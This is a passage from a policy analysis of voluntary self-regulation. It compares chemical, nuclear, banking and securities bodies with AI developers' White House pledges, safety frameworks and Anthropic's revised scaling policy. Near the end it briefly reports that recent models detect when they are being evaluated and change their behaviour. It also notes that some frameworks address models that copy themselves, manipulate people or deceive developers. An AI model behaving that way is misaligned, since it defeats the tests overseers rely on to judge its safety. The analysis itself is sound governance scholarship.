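These results qualify what the formal models imply. In the worked example, a laboratory facing a 5 per cent accident risk gained 5 by dropping the norm alone. People in experiments often keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it, perhaps because they dislike breaking a promise or have come to care about the people they have met. If a laboratory's managers disliked breaking their word more than they valued a gain of 5, they would keep the norm as long as they expected their rival to do so, which makes the game an assurance problem. But people in experiments give up only a few dollars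 by keeping their word, and nobody knows whether managers would keep theirs if it meant giving up a large share of a market.

*The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas* (Pavitt, 2018) reviews explanations for why discussion increases cooperation and concludes that talk works together with group identity, trust, and norms of reciprocity and fairness. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes tried to separate some of these factors in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988). Promises were associated with higher cooperation in groups where everyone had promised, but in groups with even one holdout, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who had not. Discussion also increased cooperation much less when the benefits went to a group other than the one that had talked.

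Both findings matter for AI developers. One company that attends a forum but refuses to commit could weaken the promises of all the others. The forum may also make its members more considerate towards one another but not towards the public.

### Talk among competing sellers

Companies that set prices also face a social dilemma, because all of them earn more if they keep prices high but each is tempted to undercut the rest. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, set up laboratory markets with two, four, six or eight sellers of an identical product and let some of them exchange messages. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. Two sellers could often keep prices up without talking, while larger groups had trouble doing so. Sellers who had talked continued to collude after the experimenters switched off the messages.

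The number of frontier developers falls within the range that Fonseca and Normann studied. If their result carries over, closed talks could have their largest effect in an industry of about this size. But the sellers in the experiment were identical, while frontier models differ in quality and price. Differences between companies make it harder for them to agree on what each should do.

The form of communication also affects coordination. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared sellers who could only announce non-binding prices with sellers who could write freely to one another. Announcements produced coordinated high prices only when there were two identical sellers, while free communication also produced them in larger markets and when sellers' costs differed. Published pledges resemble the announcements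 more than the conversations, so developers who only publish their intentions may coordinate much less than developers who can also ask each other questions.

Competitors may lie when they talk, for example by exaggerating a risk so that their rivals hold back. Cai and Wang (2006) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. In these games, one player knows a fact and advises another whose interests differ. Advisers told the truth more often, and listeners relied on them more, than theory predicts. Messages became less informative as the players' interests moved apart. Developers might therefore learn something from one another's estimates of risk, though they might learn less as the commercial stakes rise.

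The same kind of talk can sustain both restraint for the sake of safety and a cartel. In both cases people resist a private temptation for the sake of a group, trust others to do the same, and may punish those who don't. The two differ in their effect on outsiders, but these experiments mostly represent outsiders as simulated demand for the product or leave them out. An agreement to delay every new model by six weeks could give testers time to find dangerous faults, but it could also let each company sell its old model for six more weeks without competition from a better one. The companies might sincerely believe the delay is for safety and still benefit from the reduced competition.

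Outsiders can more easily tell a sound norm from collusion if they can see what the companies agreed. Others can check the purpose of a common test, and rivals can still compete to pass it first, whereas a common release date limits competition whether or not anyone uses the time for testing. Openness about what was agreed is therefore valuable even if it does not improve discussion. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, collusion continued after the conversation ended, so an agreement to keep prices up might outlast a forum, just as a sound norm might.

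### Like-minded groups

Closed talks can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

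The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which left the two cities further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Because the ratings were anonymous, people were probably not just pretending to agree. Members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, and they grow more confident when they find that others share their view.

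Later studies of mixed groups do not show the same pattern. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* examined discussions of American fiscal policy in which organisers assigned people to small groups at random. Members influenced one another, but the results did not fit a general "law" that small groups polarise. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) analysed 21 deliberative polls, events at which a broad sample of the public discusses policy with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers. It found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* reports that the views of more than 500 American voters moved closer together across party lines at a similar event.

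The difference probably comes from who takes part and how organisers run the discussion. A developers' forum may resemble the Colorado groups more than the deliberative polls. Its members compete, but many of their staff belong to the same research community, and all the members have decided that building frontier models is acceptable. If they arrive thinking that a test is probably adequate, discussion could make them surer of it, and if most arrive worried, it could make them more cautious than any of them was alone. In either case, their unanimity would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have reached their views partly by listening to each other.

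A forum could reduce this risk by inviting people who start from different assumptions, such as security specialists or critics of the industry, and by collecting each company's written estimate of a danger before anyone speaks. But outsiders would make it harder to share sensitive information and might make delegates less willing to admit a mistake.

### How far students and central bankers resemble AI executives

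Most participants in the laboratory studies were students playing for small sums. Their behaviour is evidence that promises and conversation can affect people who have a selfish reason to ignore them. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to what executives would do, since they could lose customers by keeping a promise. Executives will also meet their rivals again, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a student in a single game does not have.

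The students in these experiments also usually decide as individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in situations that mix cooperation with competition. Groups generally behaved more competitively towards each other than individuals did. They were more suspicious of the other side and better able to justify selfishness as loyalty to their own members. Since companies decide as groups, Sally's and Balliet's averages probably overstate what a conversation between two chief executives would achieve.

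Central bankers are closer to executives in seniority and expertise, and their decisions have large consequences. But they work for one institution with one legal mandate, and none of them loses business if a colleague's view prevails. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the Fed chair's preferred change in rates passes almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have little effect. Conformity at the Fed thus means deferring to one powerful person, but a forum of rival companies may have no such person.

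The comparison with the Fed fits better for the researchers whom developers send to technical meetings. Like newcomers at the Fed, many of them are still building reputations among experts who may one day employ them. Publishing their discussions might lead them to bring more data and ask fewer questions. The developers' chief executives already have reputations, and they have much more to lose commercially from what the researchers agree to.

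## Studies of self-regulation in other competitive industries

Companies that set rules for their own industry have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and in some industries outsiders have enough data to check how the companies behaved. Trade associations do not normally impose such rules. Nash, who studies corporate environmental codes, observes that they have done so only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

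### Responsible Care in the American chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

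*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but in practice it could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and submitted the result with its chief executive's signature. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. It relied instead on what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could advise slower ones, and the embarrassment of looking bad in front of other chief executives.

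Responsible Care is a good test of whether talk and peer pressure are enough. A voluntary programme without penalties invites opportunism. The worst performers may join because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once they have joined (moral hazard).

King and Lenox looked for both in a sample of 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. The data run from then to 1996, so they include three years before the programme took effect. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. To measure how visible each firm was, they asked business students which company names and brands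 they recognised.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts, though members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. Lenox and Nash later compared programmes in four industries and reported that an association willing to expel members for breaking its rules could avoid attracting the more polluting firms.

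Members did not reduce their emissions any faster than other firms. They improved more slowly in one set of statistical models, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in another that allowed for fixed differences between firms. Industry-wide toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members.

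Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this self-selection in a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used facts about a company that would make it more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft of the paper uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, without otherwise changing that plant's emissions. The method works only if Dow does not copy the cleaner New Jersey technology in Louisiana.

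Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled about three and a half years of that decline. An earlier draft of the study, which used a smaller sample, found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more certain than the size of the increase.

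*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had fewer accidents. The same companies, under the same weak rules, apparently became safer but not cleaner. The most likely reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, makes the news and reminds the public of Bhopal, whereas few people notice if a plant's emissions fall more slowly than they might have. If so, members followed the codes where they already had strong reasons to.

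### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care mostly blamed its lack of outside checks. By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the old codes with a new management system, and it later required independent certification of that system. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the certification scheme, which the council launched in 2005. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits and had to renew the certificate every three years.

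The published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

One reason may be that the auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it emitted less. The programme also had less left to achieve. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of its original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

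King is more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. The emissions data do not support this, although certification may have improved things the data do not measure. He also argues that effective programmes use campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. Coglianese and Nash similarly conclude in *Motivating without Mandates* that the most effective voluntary environmental programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, and that any effect researchers can detect from voluntary programmes is usually small.

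### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

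INPO inspected each plant every year or two. A team that included engineers and operators on loan from other utilities spent about two weeks there, watching people run the control room and carry out repairs. The team learned more this way than it could have from the plant's written procedures. It then went through the problems with the plant's managers, who had to commit to fixing them, and the next team checked whether they had.

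INPO also rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the ratings from the public. Once a year, its president showed the named plants' ratings to the utilities' chief executives in a closed meeting. The chemical association had also relied on embarrassment among peers, but its members had assessed themselves. A utility executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who knew that experienced operators had spent two weeks examining the plant.

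A poor rating also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, insured only INPO members and took their ratings into account when setting premiums. Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to care about the ratings.

INPO's self-regulation was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a utility or close its plant. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO normally handled problems privately, but King and Lenox note that it twice chose to give its own assessment to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

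His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed a regulator behind it. INPO had privately pressed the plant's owner to improve for years, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left.

Much of this is social influence backed by coercion. Rees thinks managers' beliefs also changed, and that those who had seen themselves as running ordinary power stations came to accept a special responsibility for nuclear safety. The borrowed inspectors probably helped, since they saw how better plants worked before returning to their own. But almost any sign of conviction at a utility would also have improved its rating, so it is impossible to tell from conduct alone how many managers were convinced.

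### Why the utilities could cooperate

Nuclear utilities shared the consequences of an accident to an unusual degree. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed expensive new requirements even on plants that were not at fault. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible plant's own insurance, and the contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor. Careless utilities therefore knew that careful ones had a direct financial interest in their behavior.

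The utilities also hardly competed with one another. In the 1980s most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, who generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility that spent more on training did not lose business to one that spent less. Engineers could tell another company exactly how they had prevented a failure without helping it take customers from their own.

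In the earlier worked example's terms, a utility that cut corners alone gained little, while it and its peers stood to lose a great deal. This is close to a game in which each player does better by following the norm whatever the others do. INPO mainly had to help utilities see their own risks and deal with managers who neglected them, which is easier than holding together an agreement that every member is tempted to break.

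Later events suggest that such a system can survive competition once it exists. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found no sign that safety had deteriorated, and on some measures it had improved. However, these companies competed to sell electricity, and a safe reactor that rarely shuts down produces more of it. They also still faced the same regulator, insurer and inspections.

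INPO's effect is hard to isolate. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s, but over the same period the NRC was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have nobody to compare them with. The system could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

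### The Basel Committee

The rivals in international banking regulation are countries. A government that requires its banks to hold more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) makes them safer, but it also makes their loans more expensive than those of foreign banks. In 1974, after a German bank collapsed and caused losses at banks abroad, the central bank governors of ten leading economies created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members, officials from central banks and supervisory agencies, meet in private and decide by consensus. Their agreements have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

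In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, though most of them had no say in it. The average ratio at large banks in the committee's member countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Pressure from investors may explain some of the rise, and banks also learned to move assets into forms that the rules treated as less risky.

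Years of private meetings had given the officials shared technical language and some trust, but power also helped produce the agreement. The United States and Britain settled on a joint standard in 1987, which raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Other governments, including Japan's, then had a strong reason to negotiate a common rule. Countries outside the committee could adopt the standard to show investors that their banks were sound. These incentives could operate even if nobody believed that 8 per cent was the right figure.

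A closed group of regulators may hear mainly from the industry it regulates, and critics have often accused the Basel Committee of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator's decisions towards its own interests. Their main example is Basel II, the revised standard of 2004, which let large banks use their own estimates of how risky their loans were. *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), by the political scientist Kevin Young, uses documents and interviews to trace the lobbying behind Basel II. Young found that banks had extensive access to the committee but that access did not reliably bring influence. The committee accepted some of their demands and rejected others. For instance, many large banks wanted to set their capital using full models of their loan portfolios, and the committee refused.

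Ranjit Lall drew a harsher conclusion in the same journal that year. He argued that large international banks reached the committee early, before smaller banks and other interests understood what was at stake, and shaped the rules in their own favour. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a committee can reject many of an industry's requests and still take its basic approach from that industry. A count of accepted and rejected demands would then understate the industry's influence. Capture is also a concern in AI policy, where regulators depend on developers for much of their technical knowledge.

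Since 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has reviewed its members' national rules and published grades. In 2014 it rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The EU suffered no penalty and kept several of the exceptions that had lowered its grade.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the reported model for a joint standards body among AI developers, is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It took its present form in 2007, but the system dates from a 1938 law. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so its members, unlike those of the American Chemistry Council, cannot leave and stay in business. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individuals, and their fees pay for most of its work.

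FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms and monitors trading for fraud. When its staff suspect a violation, they can demand documents and testimony. Many cases end in a settlement, and a panel hears the rest. FINRA can fine firms and individuals, suspend them or bar them from the industry.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises all of this. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The more power a private body has to put a company out of business, the more closely American courts expect a public agency to supervise it.

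Compulsory membership removes the kind of adverse selection found in Responsible Care, since bad firms cannot stay out and joining does not set good firms apart. Misconduct still occurs. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a history of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year. Nobody can say how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA, because no comparable group of brokers operates outside it.

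### The cases compared with AI development

| Case | Sanction | Outside inspection | Shared fate | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Threat of expulsion, never carried out | None required | Strong after a major accident, weak for routine pollution | Strong | Members' emissions fell no faster than other firms'; accidents fell |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Much the same | Independent auditors check management systems | The same | Strong | No detectable further effect on emissions |
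| INPO | Peer pressure, insurance costs and a regulator that can close plants | Teams drawn partly from other utilities, plus the regulator | Very strong | Weak at first | Safety improved greatly, though INPO's share is uncertain |
| Basel Committee | None of its own; national regulators enforce the rules | Published peer reviews since 2012 | Strong, because bank failures spread | Strong between banks | Wide adoption and more capital, with large loopholes |
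| FINRA | Fines, suspensions and bars | FINRA's examiners, under the SEC | Moderate | Strong | Regular penalties, but misconduct persists |

On sanctions, AI developers are closest to chemical companies in the early years of Responsible Care. No court can enforce the White House Accord, and a company can leave an industry forum at any time, although state laws such as California's carry fines. Mueller and Yoo (2025) nevertheless argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards are the most promising realistic way to govern AI, partly because they work across borders. They accept that industry can capture the process, but think that good design and government support can limit this. The chemical industry's experience suggests that this support would have to include some penalty for companies that adopt a standard without following it.

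*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one such penalty. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that lost its certificate would presumably lose that protection, which might matter to it much as insurance premiums mattered to the utilities. But Ball would also let several certifiers compete, and developers might favour the most lenient. His proposal includes safeguards against this, but their effect would depend heavily on how well government enforced them.

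Outside inspection of AI developers is increasing, but it could easily take the form that failed to reduce chemical emissions. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models, a committee to review the results and a manager responsible for both, without finding out whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model. INPO's inspectors could judge the work itself because they did the same job at other nuclear plants. A frontier developer would hesitate to let a rival's engineers watch its researchers for two weeks, so its inspectors would probably have to come from government or independent testing firms. Those organizations may find it hard to recruit people with recent experience of building frontier models.

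AI developers are only partly exposed to the consequences of one another's failures. Australia's response to the conduct of OpenAI's agents suggests that one company's failure can bring regulation on the others. But developers have no common insurer and no duty to help pay for a rival's accident. They are also much better known by name than most chemical companies. After a moderate accident, customers could move to a competitor, which would gain from the failure. Only a disaster large enough to discredit the whole industry would put developers in the same position as the utilities.

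The small number of frontier AI developers favours self-regulation. King and Lenox argue that a company as large as DuPont bears so much of the damage from its industry's bad reputation that it may gain by improving standards even if smaller firms contribute nothing. Several frontier developers are probably in that position.

Frontier AI developers compete with one another, which is their greatest difference from the nuclear power industry and also limits what they may lawfully agree to. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market, but added that an exaggerated reading of antitrust law should not block well-intended programmes. Ball thinks developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety research directly with each other, and suggests that a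 third party pass the information between them.

INPO's annual meeting would not be easy for AI developers to copy, even with a third party involved. The utilities' chief executives could see one another's ratings because none of them could use the ratings to win customers. If a forum of AI developers ranked its members' safety in the same way, the lowest-ranked company would have good reason to fear that the highest-ranked one would leak the results for commercial gain.

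## The record of AI developers' pledges and safety frameworks

INPO's inspectors spent two weeks inside nuclear plants, but no team of rival engineers does the same at AI companies. Outsiders have to judge whether developers keep their promises from evidence they can check, such as published test results, the dates of safety reports, and changes to a policy's wording. This evidence is a better guide to what companies do than to what they believe, and it is most informative when keeping a promise required the company to give something up.

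### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

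In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the eight commitments using the commitments' own wording. Two team members separately scored every company on each indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a "no" means that it found no adequate evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise without saying so.

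The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The gap is the size that would result if one figure counted Palantir, a data analysis company, as meeting all three security indicators and the other counted it as meeting none. Ten of the other 15 companies scored zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, because full details of a company's defences would help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator, so the others could probably have said more.

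Scores on third-party reporting averaged 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for these low scores, because the commitment was about offering rewards to people who find flaws, and companies normally want to publicise such rewards.

Some of the high scores mean little. Labelling averaged 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to advertise them. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the White House's list, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Members of Responsible Care likewise improved most where they already had strong reasons to.

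The study cannot show what the pledges changed, because it scored the companies only once. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report within six months what they have done to meet each commitment, partly to make clear which of those actions they would have taken anyway.

### Why forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the six highest places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent.

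These two results largely concern the same companies, because the July group consisted of the six forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. But it is only one company, and it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024, so its score is weak evidence that forum membership matters more than signing early.

Socialisation could explain the members' higher scores. They meet regularly, exchange information about risks, and help prepare technical reports on how to carry out voluntary commitments. A company that attended such meetings for a year and a half might come to see thorough testing as normal.

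Self-selection explains the scores just as well. The companies that built the most capable models already had safety teams, faced the most public attention and had the most to lose from strict regulation, so they had reasons to found a forum and to do what the White House asked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software to businesses, so promises about the dangers of frontier models suited them less well. The scoring also slightly favoured forum members, who earned one of the 30 indicators largely through their membership, which accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

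The dates when companies joined the forum do not help separate the two explanations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month that they signed the commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and scored lowest of the six, at 66.7 per cent each. Their lower scores could mean that time in the forum improved conduct, or that the most committed companies founded it. To tell which, researchers would need scores for the same companies before and after they joined, and for similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox had this kind of data for chemical emissions.

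### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first on 19 September that year, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The framework consisted of "if-then" promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI published a framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

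Later that May, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed frameworks that signatories had published before the Seoul summit. Its December 2025 edition compared twelve.

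Anthropic gives its own policy some of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. In the post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The order of events fits this claim, but METR was recommending such frameworks to everyone, and most of the other companies published theirs only after promising governments in Seoul that they would. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, METR and Anthropic were the norm entrepreneurs, and later companies joined a cascade in which governments and peers expected a framework from any serious developer.

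METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Levels of capability that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
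| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies converged most on elements that leave them considerable freedom. All twelve frameworks provide for oversight and for their own revision, but a third set no condition under which the company would stop developing a model. Six companies included all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, included four.

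The frameworks also differed in the dangers they covered. The most common were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some frameworks dealt with models that might copy themselves, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere's framework focused on more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Frameworks that contain the same element can differ greatly in what they require. Microsoft promised to pause development and release if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA's framework counts as having a condition for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Even a precise promise could demand little. xAI's numerical limit for honesty would allow it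 to release a model that gave dishonest answers just under half the time on a particular test.

The later frameworks seem partly to imitate earlier ones while leaving out the most binding parts. Some of these omissions may be innocent, since a company whose models are well behind the frontier has less need for rules about catastrophe.

Even a company that follows its framework exactly may be relying on tests that don't work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Publishing more test results would not solve this problem. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier developers, and judged the voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. He included them because, in practice, they govern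 the most capable systems.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A pledge to pause AI development is the hardest to keep, because a company that pauses may lose its place in the market. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

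Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its changes as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

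In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Nobody could say clearly when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
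- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's experience complicates Checkel's view that uncertainty helps persuasion. The company had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its case was weak because unclear tests left it uncertain. Listeners who are uncertain may be more willing to reconsider, but a persuader who is also uncertain may lack the evidence to convince them.

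Critics thought Anthropic was giving up its central promise when it became inconvenient. Futurism compared the change to OpenAI's earlier move away from its founding ideals after taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

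The trouble with that defence is that competitors were always likely to press ahead. A promise to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, since a developer gives up little by pausing when they do. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had never promised as much as people thought. Earlier versions of its policy had always allowed revision, and in them Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

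The formal models provide a better defence of conditional commitments. A company that promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to hold back too. Version 3.0 includes commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is how a player in an assurance problem should behave. But such a promise works only if rivals can tell when it applies, and Anthropic decides when it is confident enough.

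Anthropic did not claim that AI had become less dangerous. If its reasons were sincere, its managers still believed in the norm but withdrew the promise because they expected competition to make it useless. Or they may have reached, without noticing, a conclusion that suited the business, as Moravcsik thinks de Gaulle did. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the long public explanation shows that Anthropic expected disapproval and so recognised that others held it to a norm.

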